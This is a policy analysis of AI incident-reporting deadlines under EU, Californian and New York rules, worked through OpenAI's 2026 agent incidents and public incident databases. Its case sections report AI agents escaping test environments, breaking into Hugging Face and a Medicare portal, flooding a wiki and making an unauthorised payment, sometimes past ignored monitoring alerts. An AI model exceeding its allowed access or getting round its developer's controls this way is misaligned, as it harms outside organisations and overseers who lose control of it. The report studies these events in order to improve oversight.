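Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't itself repeal those laws, so it doesn't exempt developers from them. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

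Under SB 53, California's emergency office may accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. Federal preemption would therefore matter most if Congress barred state reporting without requiring comparable federal reporting.

Australia at first chose to rely mainly on existing laws, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 didn't propose a separate AI act. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal, and officials learned of it only in September. By November the government was planning a crackdown, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia can't rely on foreign reporting laws to learn of incidents. Under SB 53, for instance, reports go to an office in California, and the law doesn't require that office to warn other countries.

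### What developers have filed in Europe

The Commission published a form for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. Ten months later, it confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about its agents taking over a German wiki. Hennis notes that the Commission didn't say when it received the report or which provision required it. Nobody died and no infrastructure failed, so the event doesn't obviously meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

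OpenAI may have reported more than it had to. One reason could be that the code of practice says a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission's reporting form gives the same assurance. This makes filing less risky for a company that fears a report will look like a confession. Another likely reason is publicity. A company gains little by staying silent once journalists have the story, so a report filed then is weak evidence of how companies treat incidents that nobody else knows about.

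OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the AI Act did require that report but may not require one for future incidents. Whether a regulator learns of an agent's escape would then depend partly on what the agent damaged.

In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission still had to ask for the number of incidents, so either it had not received all the reports or they had too little detail for it to count the incidents. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, but the Commission had not announced any enforcement step when it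 confirmed OpenAI's filing.

### One death, three suspects

A hypothetical case shows how far these rules differ. A hospital uses a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Company T supplies the system, which it built on a general-purpose model from company M. M has signed the EU code and counts as a frontier developer in California and New York. In this example, Article 73 already applies in practice, and the system is new and isn't legally a medical device.

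On day 0, a 61-year-old man arrives with stomach pain. The system gives him a low priority, and five hours later he dies in the waiting room from a ruptured artery. The model may have misjudged his symptoms, the data feed from the blood pressure monitor may have delivered a wrong reading, or the nurse who entered his symptoms may have left something out.

| Day | What people learn | Article 73 | Code of practice |
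|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The man dies, and nobody questions the ranking | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 2 | A doctor reviewing the death notices the low priority | The hospital has 24 hours to tell T | Nothing due, because M doesn't know |
| 3 | The hospital tells T, which suspects a link | T must report immediately, and by day 13 at the latest | Nothing due |
| 5 | T reruns the model on the stored input and gets a low priority 50 times out of 50 | T adds this to its report | Nothing due |
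| 8 | T tells M about the death | No change | M's ten days start |
| 11 | The hospital finds that the feed had sent a blood pressure reading 90 minutes old | T adds this to its report | M can include it |
| 18 | T and the hospital are still investigating | No change | M's initial report is due if it reasonably suspects its model |
| 24 | With the correct reading, the model gives a high priority in 49 of 50 runs | T can name the feed as the likely cause | M can add this to an update |
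| 40 | The nurse recalls that the man said he had fainted, which she didn't enter | T completes its report | M can add this to an update |
| 46 | The case is still open | No change | M's first four-week update is due |
| 50 | T repairs the feed, and all sides close the case | No change | M has until day 110 to send its final report |

On day 3, T can truthfully report that its system ranked the man low, that he died, and that it hasn't yet checked the model, the feed or the nurse's entries. The rerun on day 5 shows that the ranking wasn't a random error, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the model, since a faulty model can make the same mistake every time. T can only tell whether the model or the feed was at fault by using the correct blood pressure reading, which the hospital holds.

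If T had waited until day 24, it might have argued that its system worked as intended and the hospital's feed had failed. It might also have argued that the nurse made an unexpected user error by forgetting a symptom, though such lapses are to be expected in a crowded emergency department. The suspicion trigger for deaths prevents this by requiring T to report while all three explanations are still possible.

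If the triage system is a medical device, as many are, Article 73 would require T to report only infringements of fundamental rights, and the death would fall under EU medical device law. That law also sets a ten-day limit for deaths, and it requires a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable to report it anyway. It already applies, so a regulator can learn of a death like this one today, even though Article 73 has no practical effect yet.

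If the hospital were in California or New York, neither state's AI law would require anyone to report the death, however long the investigation took. T doesn't train frontier models. M does, but nobody stole its model's weights, M didn't lose control of the model, the model didn't deceive M, and one death falls far short of a catastrophic risk.

In a variant of this example where the state laws apply, M's model runs as an agent on the hospital's computers and switches off a patient alarm against instructions, and a patient dies. M learns of the death on day 8. By day 12, M has enough evidence to reasonably believe that it lost control of the agent, and on day 30 it concludes that it did.

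| Rule | If the clock starts on day 8 | On day 12 | On day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days, as in the EU code | Day 18 | Day 22 | Day 40 |
| California, 15 days | Day 23 | Day 27 | Day 45 |
| New York, 72 hours | Day 11 | Day 15 | Day 33 |

M's reporting period would start on day 8 under the EU code and on day 30 in New York, where it starts when M makes its determination. M could therefore report to New York 15 days later than to the AI Office, even though New York's deadline is shorter. In California, the period would start when M "discovered" the incident, which could mean when it learned of the death or when it understood what had happened. If the agent were still running in other hospitals and could switch off more alarms, the 24-hour rule would apply once M discovered the danger.

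### How long the deadline should be

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it or reasonably believing it had occurred. The state's later SB 53 allows 15 days. New York then adopted much of California's approach but kept a 72-hour deadline.

Industry argues that short deadlines burden companies and make reports less accurate. Latham & Watkins warn that the EU's short deadlines come with an extensive form, and a company that misses them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. To avoid the fine, a provider might report every death near its product, as anxious drug companies do. The engineers who could find the cause would also spend the first days writing the report. These arguments support a shorter form more than a later deadline, since a provider can quickly send the four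 items California requires.

Safety advocates reply that AI faults can spread faster than a company can explain them. The same model may run in thousands of products, and an agent that has escaped its limits may still be active. Suppose T supplies 100 hospitals that each rank 200 patients a day, and its model wrongly gives a low priority to 1 patient in 10,000, or two patients a day. If T reports on day 6, within 72 hours of learning of the death, instead of on day 13, the authority can warn the other hospitals a week sooner and could prevent 14 wrong rankings. If the fault is in one hospital's data feed, the other 99 gain nothing from the early report. T doesn't know on day 6 which case it is in, and a wrong guess has worse consequences when more hospitals share its model.

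Even so, advocates have raised issues other than the number of days. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, several organisations and researchers ask for full enforcement and the capacity to check what developers declare about themselves. An authority without that capacity would gain little from an earlier report. In T's case, Article 73 gives the authority another seven days to act, which is as much time as the shorter deadline saves.

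## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly left their training and testing environments and acted on other organisations' websites and systems. OpenAI published dates for several of these incidents, and the Australian government released its correspondence about one, so it's possible to measure how long each stage took between event and report. The incidents aren't a representative sample, because OpenAI found most of them itself and chose how to describe them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the weeks after OpenAI's best-known incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

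### Hugging Face: early signs and a late alert

OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published six weeks later, and from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices agents getting access they weren't supposed to have |
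| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test run continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without a known culprit |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
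| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert, and staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Counting from 11 July, OpenAI took eight days to notice suspicious activity and nine to connect it with Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face that same day, 20 July, and the public the next day, so a 72-hour deadline starting on 20 July would have saved no time. Faster detection could have saved up to nine days, or prevented the intrusion if OpenAI had acted on the earlier signs.

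OpenAI concedes that some of those signs could have led to an earlier response. The on-call staff who investigated the alert on 27 June traced it to a test run and decided they did not need to stop it. The managers who handled the security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of what another team had seen in late May.

A drug company is treated as knowing whatever anyone working for it knows. By that standard, OpenAI knew in late May only that agents had access they shouldn't have had. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks later, so a law that requires reports only after harm would not have required one at that point.

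If a law had instead required developers to report within 72 hours whenever agents got past their limits, the alert on 27 June would have led to a notice by 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion. It's far from certain that the notice would have helped, since OpenAI's own staff, who knew much more than an official would have, thought the run could continue. But an official might have asked whether anyone at the company had seen similar behaviour before, and a proper answer would have included the observation from May.

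Outsiders can't fully check OpenAI's account of the early signs. The company brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period excludes the signs in May and June and the detection on 19 July. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the investigators also had only a few days at OpenAI's offices.

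### How far the victim's notice helped

For three days after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, OpenAI knew about the intrusion but saw itself as a possible victim and did not suspect its own agents. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but at first nothing connected that alert with Hugging Face.

The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its evidence. By comparing their evidence, the two companies confirmed the link within a day, which neither had done alone.

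Hugging Face's investigation therefore helped a great deal, but the company's public notice probably helped much less. OpenAI would presumably have contacted Hugging Face about the credentials even without knowing about the intrusion. The notice may have helped OpenAI's staff see sooner what the credentials meant, which might have saved hours.

A more detailed notice might have helped OpenAI find the link sooner. If Hugging Face had already found the traces of OpenAI's systems by 17 July, it could have mentioned them when OpenAI got in touch as a customer, and OpenAI might have made the connection three days earlier. It isn't clear when Hugging Face noticed those traces or recognised whose they were. Publishing them would also have been risky, because an intruder can route an attack through somebody else's systems, and Hugging Face might have accused an innocent company. Exchanging technical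 details confidentially, perhaps through an authority, would avoid that problem, but it would work only if each company shared enough detail to match the two cases.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days to the first email

The Medicare case took much longer, and OpenAI's decision about when to notify accounts for a large part of the delay. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a government portal for Medicare statistics early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. (Some accounts date the access to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

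| Stage | From | To | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detects the access | 19 June | Recorded internally by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI notifies the agency | 12 August | Email on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency opens the email | 10 September | 11 September | 1 day |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days |
| Senior officials learn of the incident | 15 September | 19 September | 4 days |

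The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but not when it first found the access. If it found the access a week before that date, detection took 47 days and notification another 36. Regardless of when the team found it, OpenAI took 83 days to send its first notice, and senior officials learned of the incident on day 92.

Several changes could have shortened those 92 days. The table assumes that OpenAI became aware on 12 August and that the other delays stayed the same unless otherwise noted.

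| Change | Notice sent | Senior officials told | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 September | 19 September | 0 |
| 15-day deadline from awareness | 27 August | 5 September | 14 |
| 72-hour deadline | 15 August | 24 August | 26 |
| 24-hour deadline | 13 August | 22 August | 28 |
| Detection in half the time, no deadline | 14 August | 23 August | 27 |
| 72-hour deadline, and officials told within a day | 15 August | 16 August | 34 |
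| 72-hour deadline, and detection in half the time | 19 July | 28 July | 53 |

A 72-hour deadline would have saved almost as much time as halving the detection lag. In the Hugging Face case it would have saved no time, because OpenAI told the victim on the day it found the link. Shortening the deadline from 72 hours to 24 would have saved only two more days.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

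The extra weeks didn't produce a complete account. The five-paragraph email identified the affected page, outlined what the agent had done and said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records. It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI may have needed some of the 29 days to check whether the agent had reached patients' records, but it could have sent the rest of the email earlier and marked that question as open. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) that the government wasn't confident it understood what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing on 22 September.

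The harm was small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information the agent reached "not particularly sensitive". But the weakness remained for a month after OpenAI knew about it, and someone else could have found it in that time. The agency began fixing it only after reading the email.

The Australian authorities hadn't noticed the intrusion either, and an inquiry is to examine why. OpenAI discovered it when the Hugging Face incident, which happened a month later, led the company to search its old records. Without that search, perhaps nobody would ever have reported the intrusion.

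### An inbox checked once a day

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day. They missed the email on Thursday and found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. After the weekend they began testing whether the weakness was real, and on Tuesday they confirmed it.

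Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on the same Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were not told until nine days after the email. Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny, although the email had offered a briefing twelve days earlier.

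Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable, and he had a point. OpenAI used a channel meant for outsiders who find a flaw, and its email concerned a "security vulnerability", so staff who read many such tips could easily have taken it for routine. OpenAI also had better contacts. Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman hadn't mentioned the incident.

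The agency was also slow. Its security operations centre worked around the clock, but nobody there was watching the inbox. To report an incident, a US nuclear plant telephones a duty officer at the NRC, who can ask questions and alert others immediately. If OpenAI had called the operations centre, or someone there had been watching the inbox, the agency could have started its checks on Thursday morning instead of the following Monday.

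The recipient's delay would matter even more under a short deadline. With a 72-hour deadline, the nine days between OpenAI's email and the briefing of senior officials would have been three times as long as the time OpenAI had to report. A law can easily fix part of this by requiring a named office to staff a telephone line, but the staff also need to know whom to tell next.

### The German wiki: noticed in June, published in September

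Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the company took to detect or report its agents' takeover of DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the decade before the agents began writing there. They left between 15,000 and 18,000 posts, depending on the source, over about two months.

The wiki's moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this didn't prove who ran them, because anyone can choose such a name. The public learned of the incident when a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective published a report on 4 September, at least 66 days after the moderators noticed.

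The researchers also found that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had viewed the site. They inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the activity and stopped it. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, and unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. The next day it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the episode.

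OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident. Security teams have an established routine for telling victims, and OpenAI went public a day after finding the link to Hugging Face. It had no comparable routine for misalignment, so the wiki case could go unreported for weeks without anyone missing a deadline.

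The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction. Anyone may edit the wiki, so writing there doesn't clearly count as a break-in, and it's hard to identify a serious harm. Still, OpenAI could have told the moderators whose agents were filling their site without deciding which category the incident belonged to.

Questions from politicians didn't make the case public either. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. Within days of the wiki report, outside researchers found 12 more affected sites, with activity before and after the period they had first described, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's published cases included none of these sites.

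### Nineteen published cases and more than 100 notices

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, including four added that week. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months later. All four new cases dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

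In one case, an agent made an unauthorised payment on 26 June. OpenAI discovered it in September, 67 to 96 days later. A reporting deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have fallen 70 to 99 days after the payment. OpenAI published the case in mid-October, so such a deadline might have brought disclosure forward by about two to six weeks.

The latest of the 19 cases happened on 6 October, and OpenAI published it within ten days. By then OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and testing, so detection may have improved. But a list compiled in mid-October can include an October case only if someone found it quickly. Any October case that takes three months to detect will be missing until January, so for now the list makes recent detection look faster than it is.

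Dates also vary between accounts. Forlini puts the earliest case in January, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates it to the previous October. Fried and Sabin describe one case that covers two similar events, one in October and one in January, which probably explains the difference. An incident form that asked for the first and last known occurrence would prevent this confusion.

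OpenAI has notified far more organisations than it has published cases. By 26 September it had notified more than 100, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without permission or affected the availability of its services. It also sends a notice when it is unsure, for example when it can't tell whether the organisation meant the data to be public, so a notice doesn't establish that anyone suffered a breach.

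An outsider can't tell how many of the 100 notices belong to one of the 19 published cases. The gap between the two numbers doesn't prove that OpenAI is hiding the rest, because one case may involve several organisations and some notices may concern events that turn out to be harmless. If OpenAI published anonymous entries for the other notices, with the dates of occurrence, detection and notice, outsiders could tell how many belong to a published case without learning which organisations were involved.

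To find these events, OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of old records, one month of activity at a time. AI systems filter the records in several passes before people examine what remains. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the search uses about 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. Thirty days of searching at that rate costs at least $15 million, or roughly $150,000 for each organisation notified so far. Smaller developers couldn't afford such a search and wouldn't attempt one to meet a filing deadline. The search is also possible only because OpenAI kept the records.

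### Six days, twelve days or no limit

On 16 September, twelve days after the wiki report, OpenAI announced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks.

| Track | Time until OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
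| Larger investigation | No fixed limit |

The periods presumably start from the team's decision rather than from the first suspicion, so the review itself would have no time limit. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation is complete, though legal and security obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks a case should be public can take it to senior leadership if colleagues disagree.

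OpenAI's rationale is that no industry-wide standard exists and that sharing cases early helps others learn from them. It wants to favour openness even when unsure that an incident matters. That is a sensible way to handle incidents whose causes are found late. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, also hoped the scheme would inform future standards and regulations.

The open-ended track is the main weakness of OpenAI's scheme. Unlike most tiered deadlines, the scheme allows more time for the cases most likely to have hurt somebody else. The open-ended track will generally apply to complex cases that involve third parties, as the Hugging Face, Medicare portal and wiki incidents all did. If the scheme had existed in August, OpenAI could have put the Medicare case on that track and sent its email on 10 September without breaking any commitment. On the 12-day track, it would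 have had to publish by 28 August.

The risk of alerting other attackers is a good reason to delay a public announcement, but not to delay telling the victim. OpenAI could keep the open-ended track for publication and commit to notifying any affected organisation within three days.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, objects that voluntary disclosure has limits and wants existing laws expanded to cover such incidents. Under a voluntary scheme, the penalty for silence (F in the filing rule) has no legal component. OpenAI had strong reasons to publish in September 2026 because journalists, legislators and state attorneys general were asking questions. Those reasons may fade, and a developer that nobody is watching may never have had them. OpenAI doesn't argue that voluntary rules are enough. A week before it announced the scheme, Lehane, its chief global affairs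 officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

### Which legal deadlines would have applied

OpenAI has signed the EU code of practice, and in May 2026 it published a framework explaining how its practices fit that code and California's SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026), so it knew of both sets of deadlines before any of the discoveries described here. The table applies these deadlines to the three main incidents. It also applies New York's RAISE Act, as if the act were already in force, and an invented rule for comparison. It uses 20 July and 12 August as the dates of awareness.

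| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 17 August, if the breach was serious enough | No clear category |
| California, 15 days | 4 August, but only if the entry on deception applied | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July, on a similar condition | Probably no report | Probably no report |
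| Invented rule: 72 hours for any unauthorised access by an agent | 23 July | 15 August | Doubtful, since anyone may edit the wiki |

The Hugging Face intrusion fits the EU code best. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, four days before a report to the AI Office would have been due, so the code's deadline wouldn't have led to earlier disclosure. There is some legal doubt about whether the rules covered the incident, because an internal research model not meant for release did most of the damage, and the AI Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part, so the company would have had trouble arguing that the rules didn't apply.

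Hugging Face may also have had a deadline. If the intruders had obtained personal data covered by the GDPR and put people at risk, the 72-hour period for reporting the breach could have started before Hugging Face knew who they were. A victim can often report before the developer does, because the victim's duty to report depends on what happened to its data, not on whose agent was responsible.

The Medicare case is harder to classify. The agent entered a government system without permission but reached only statistics of little sensitivity, so OpenAI could argue that the breach wasn't "serious". Even if OpenAI had reported by 17 August, the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which might not have passed it on to the Australian government. Australia had no AI incident law, though the government now plans one for 2027. A 72-hour rule could therefore have saved 26 days only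 if OpenAI also had a duty to notify the affected country or organisation directly.

California's law probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Medicare or wiki incidents, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury and neither event clearly involved a catastrophic risk. Johnston likewise told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events. The California law's entry on deception might cover the Hugging Face incident if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI would have had to make that judgment by 4 August, three weeks before it published its technical report.

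The wiki is the hardest case for every rule in the table. The European Commission wouldn't say when it received OpenAI's report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it before or after the researchers published. Researchers believe that OpenAI had authorised the agents involved to use the web, so a rule about agents escaping from closed test environments would not have covered the wiki.

In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It plans internal triggers for escalating such cases, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff could recognise both without knowing the cause or finding any harm. If the same triggers had started a legal deadline, OpenAI would have had to report what its internal team saw in late May, and the wiki as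 soon as its staff found the posts.

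## What AI incident databases show about detection lag

OpenAI said when the incident occurred and when it was discovered for some of its 19 published cases. For most other AI incidents, the only available dates come from public databases, which rely mainly on news reports. These databases usually record when an incident happened and when the public heard of it, but not when the developer noticed it.

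### Four public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) started in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to one already listed. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) counted 6,173 reports in May 2026. By mid-November, incident numbers on the AIID home page had reached 1828. The true number of incidents may be slightly lower, because editors retire duplicates.

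The database is growing faster than it was a year ago. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and a later roundup (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 for May to July 2026. Some of the increase depends on what the editors choose to research. After seeing reports of fake videos about Kosovo's election, Atherton worked backwards through the local press, and 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo.

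The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor identifies events automatically from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then picks out AI incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). In November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined.

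A growth rate calculated from the OECD's totals would be unreliable. The OECD showed 17,629 entries when the newest was dated 14 September 2026, but an OECD page whose newest entry was dated 16 September showed only 17,048. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, so a jump around that time may be due to the new method.

Like the AIID, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) uses public sources, open submissions and editors. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) puts the number of incidents in AIAAIC in the hundreds. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports, for example by severity of harm. It adds no new incidents, so it can't be used to check the AIID's dates independently.

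| Collection | Who makes the entries | Dates stored |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Editors, from public submissions | Incident date, and the dates on which each report was published, downloaded and submitted |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news articles | One date per entry, which can be the date of the coverage |
| AIAAIC | Editors, from public submissions | Year only, as of 2022 |
| MIT tracker | A language model, from AIID reports | Those of the AIID |

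The entry for AIAAIC comes from *Why We Need to Know More*, a comparison by Turri and Dzombak. A record that gives only the year of an incident doesn't distinguish January from December, so a lag of a few weeks can't be calculated from it.

The OECD's single date can also mislead. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* is dated 31 July 2026, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The software classed the event as a hazard because it found no sign of actual harm, even though its own summary mentions breaches at two companies. A search limited to incidents would therefore miss it.

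### Publicity is not detection

Of the four databases, only the AIID allows a reasonable calculation of lag. According to its *Apps and Summaries*, it charts the time between each incident and the first published report. This measures how long an incident took to become public, which can be longer or shorter than the time the developer took to notice it.

The AIID dates the Hugging Face intrusion to 11 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI, the developer, didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after the announcement. In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI had recorded the access by 12 August, weeks before the public heard about it.

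The incident date itself is often uncertain. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to use the first of these dates that they can establish:

1. when the harmful event occurred
2. when harm first occurred in an ongoing episode
3. the earliest identifiable event in a connected series
4. a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
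5. the first public report of harm
6. publication of the main source

When nobody knows when a harm began, an editor may use the date of the first public report as the incident date. This is a sensible way to file an incident, but it makes the measured lag zero. Incidents with the most obscure beginnings, which may well have gone unnoticed longest, can appear to have been detected immediately. One entry describes a four-year catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager but has an incident date of 13 July 2026.

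Four of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 have no incident date. Two others are dated 1 January 2020, probably because the editors knew only the year. The entry on Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey is dated 3 February 2023, three days before the earthquake. A three-day error barely changes the measured lag for an incident that took a year to surface, but it is a serious distortion when the typical lag is a day.

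### The lags that researchers have measured

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* measured reporting lag for two kinds of incident in the AIID by subtracting the incident date from the report date.

| | Self-driving vehicles | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 75 | 296 |
| Reports on them | 565 | 1,114 |
| Period | July 2014 to February 2025 | March 2017 to September 2025 |
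| Mean lag | 170 days | 17 days, after 2021 |
| Median lag | About 17 days, from a fitted curve | 1 day, after 2021 |

The median for self-driving vehicles comes from the log-normal curve that the researchers fitted to the delays. It is a tenth of the mean, so a few very slow cases account for most of the mean. The calculation also overstates the time to first publicity if it includes later articles about the same crash, such as coverage of a lawsuit.

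The short lag for deepfakes is only weak evidence of effective detection, because a deepfake meant to deceive the public is visible as soon as someone posts it, whereas a biased hiring tool can go unnoticed for years. Before 2019, even deepfakes often had lags of several years, because people identified them in retrospect.

The researchers also discarded negative lags and lags of more than five years, which together usually made up 8–13% of the records. Discarding long lags can remove typing errors, but it also removes the slowest genuine cases. Adding one incident with a ten-year lag to 75 incidents with a mean lag of 170 days would raise the mean to about 216 days.

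No published study appears to have measured how long developers take to notice AI incidents in general. The AIID can't be used to calculate this because it has no field for the date of detection. The date is sometimes in the text of a report. For example, Weill Cornell Medicine told patients that it had learned on 6 September 2026 of an unauthorised use of their data in AI tools. But most news articles don't give the date, and a researcher would have to read thousands of reports to find the ones that do.

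News coverage is also a poor guide to the number of incidents. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, companies filed up to 22 of these reports a month, while the AIID recorded no more than four incidents a month. The two series had a correlation of 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't produce a statistically significant correlation. After Cruise halted its driverless service in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to almost none, but the AIID recorded more self-driving incidents because of the press attention.

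Media attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a larger share while others have declined. Newspapers may take longer to report a fault in an area that gets less attention, even if the developer finds it just as quickly.

### Why recent years look faster

Suppose 100 incidents happen on 1 July every year, and 50 of them become public after one month, 30 after 12 months and 20 after 24 months. The mean lag is then (50 × 1 + 30 × 12 + 20 × 24) / 100 = 8.9 months for every year's incidents. But a researcher who opens the database at the end of 2026 would see a mean lag of 8.9 months for incidents from 2024, 5.1 months for 2025 and one month for 2026, because some incidents from the last two years are not yet public.

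| Year of incident | Incidents public by the end of 2026 | Mean lag among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 8.9 months |
| 2025 | 80 | 5.1 months |
| 2026 | 50 | 1.0 month |

Incidents from 2025 and 2026 that take longer to detect haven't become public yet, so detection seems to have become nine times faster in two years and the number of incidents seems to have halved. A fairer comparison would count only the incidents that became public within six months of happening, which gives 50 in each year.

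Late additions to the AIID raise its counts for past years. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) counts 233 incidents in 2024, up 56.4% on 2023, and according to Globaia, the next edition of the same index gives 362 for 2025. But of the 148 entries that editors added between May and July 2026, 41 are dated 2025 and 12 are older. If the index counts by incident date and didn't yet include those 41, its figure for 2025 should now be 403. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years keep changing.

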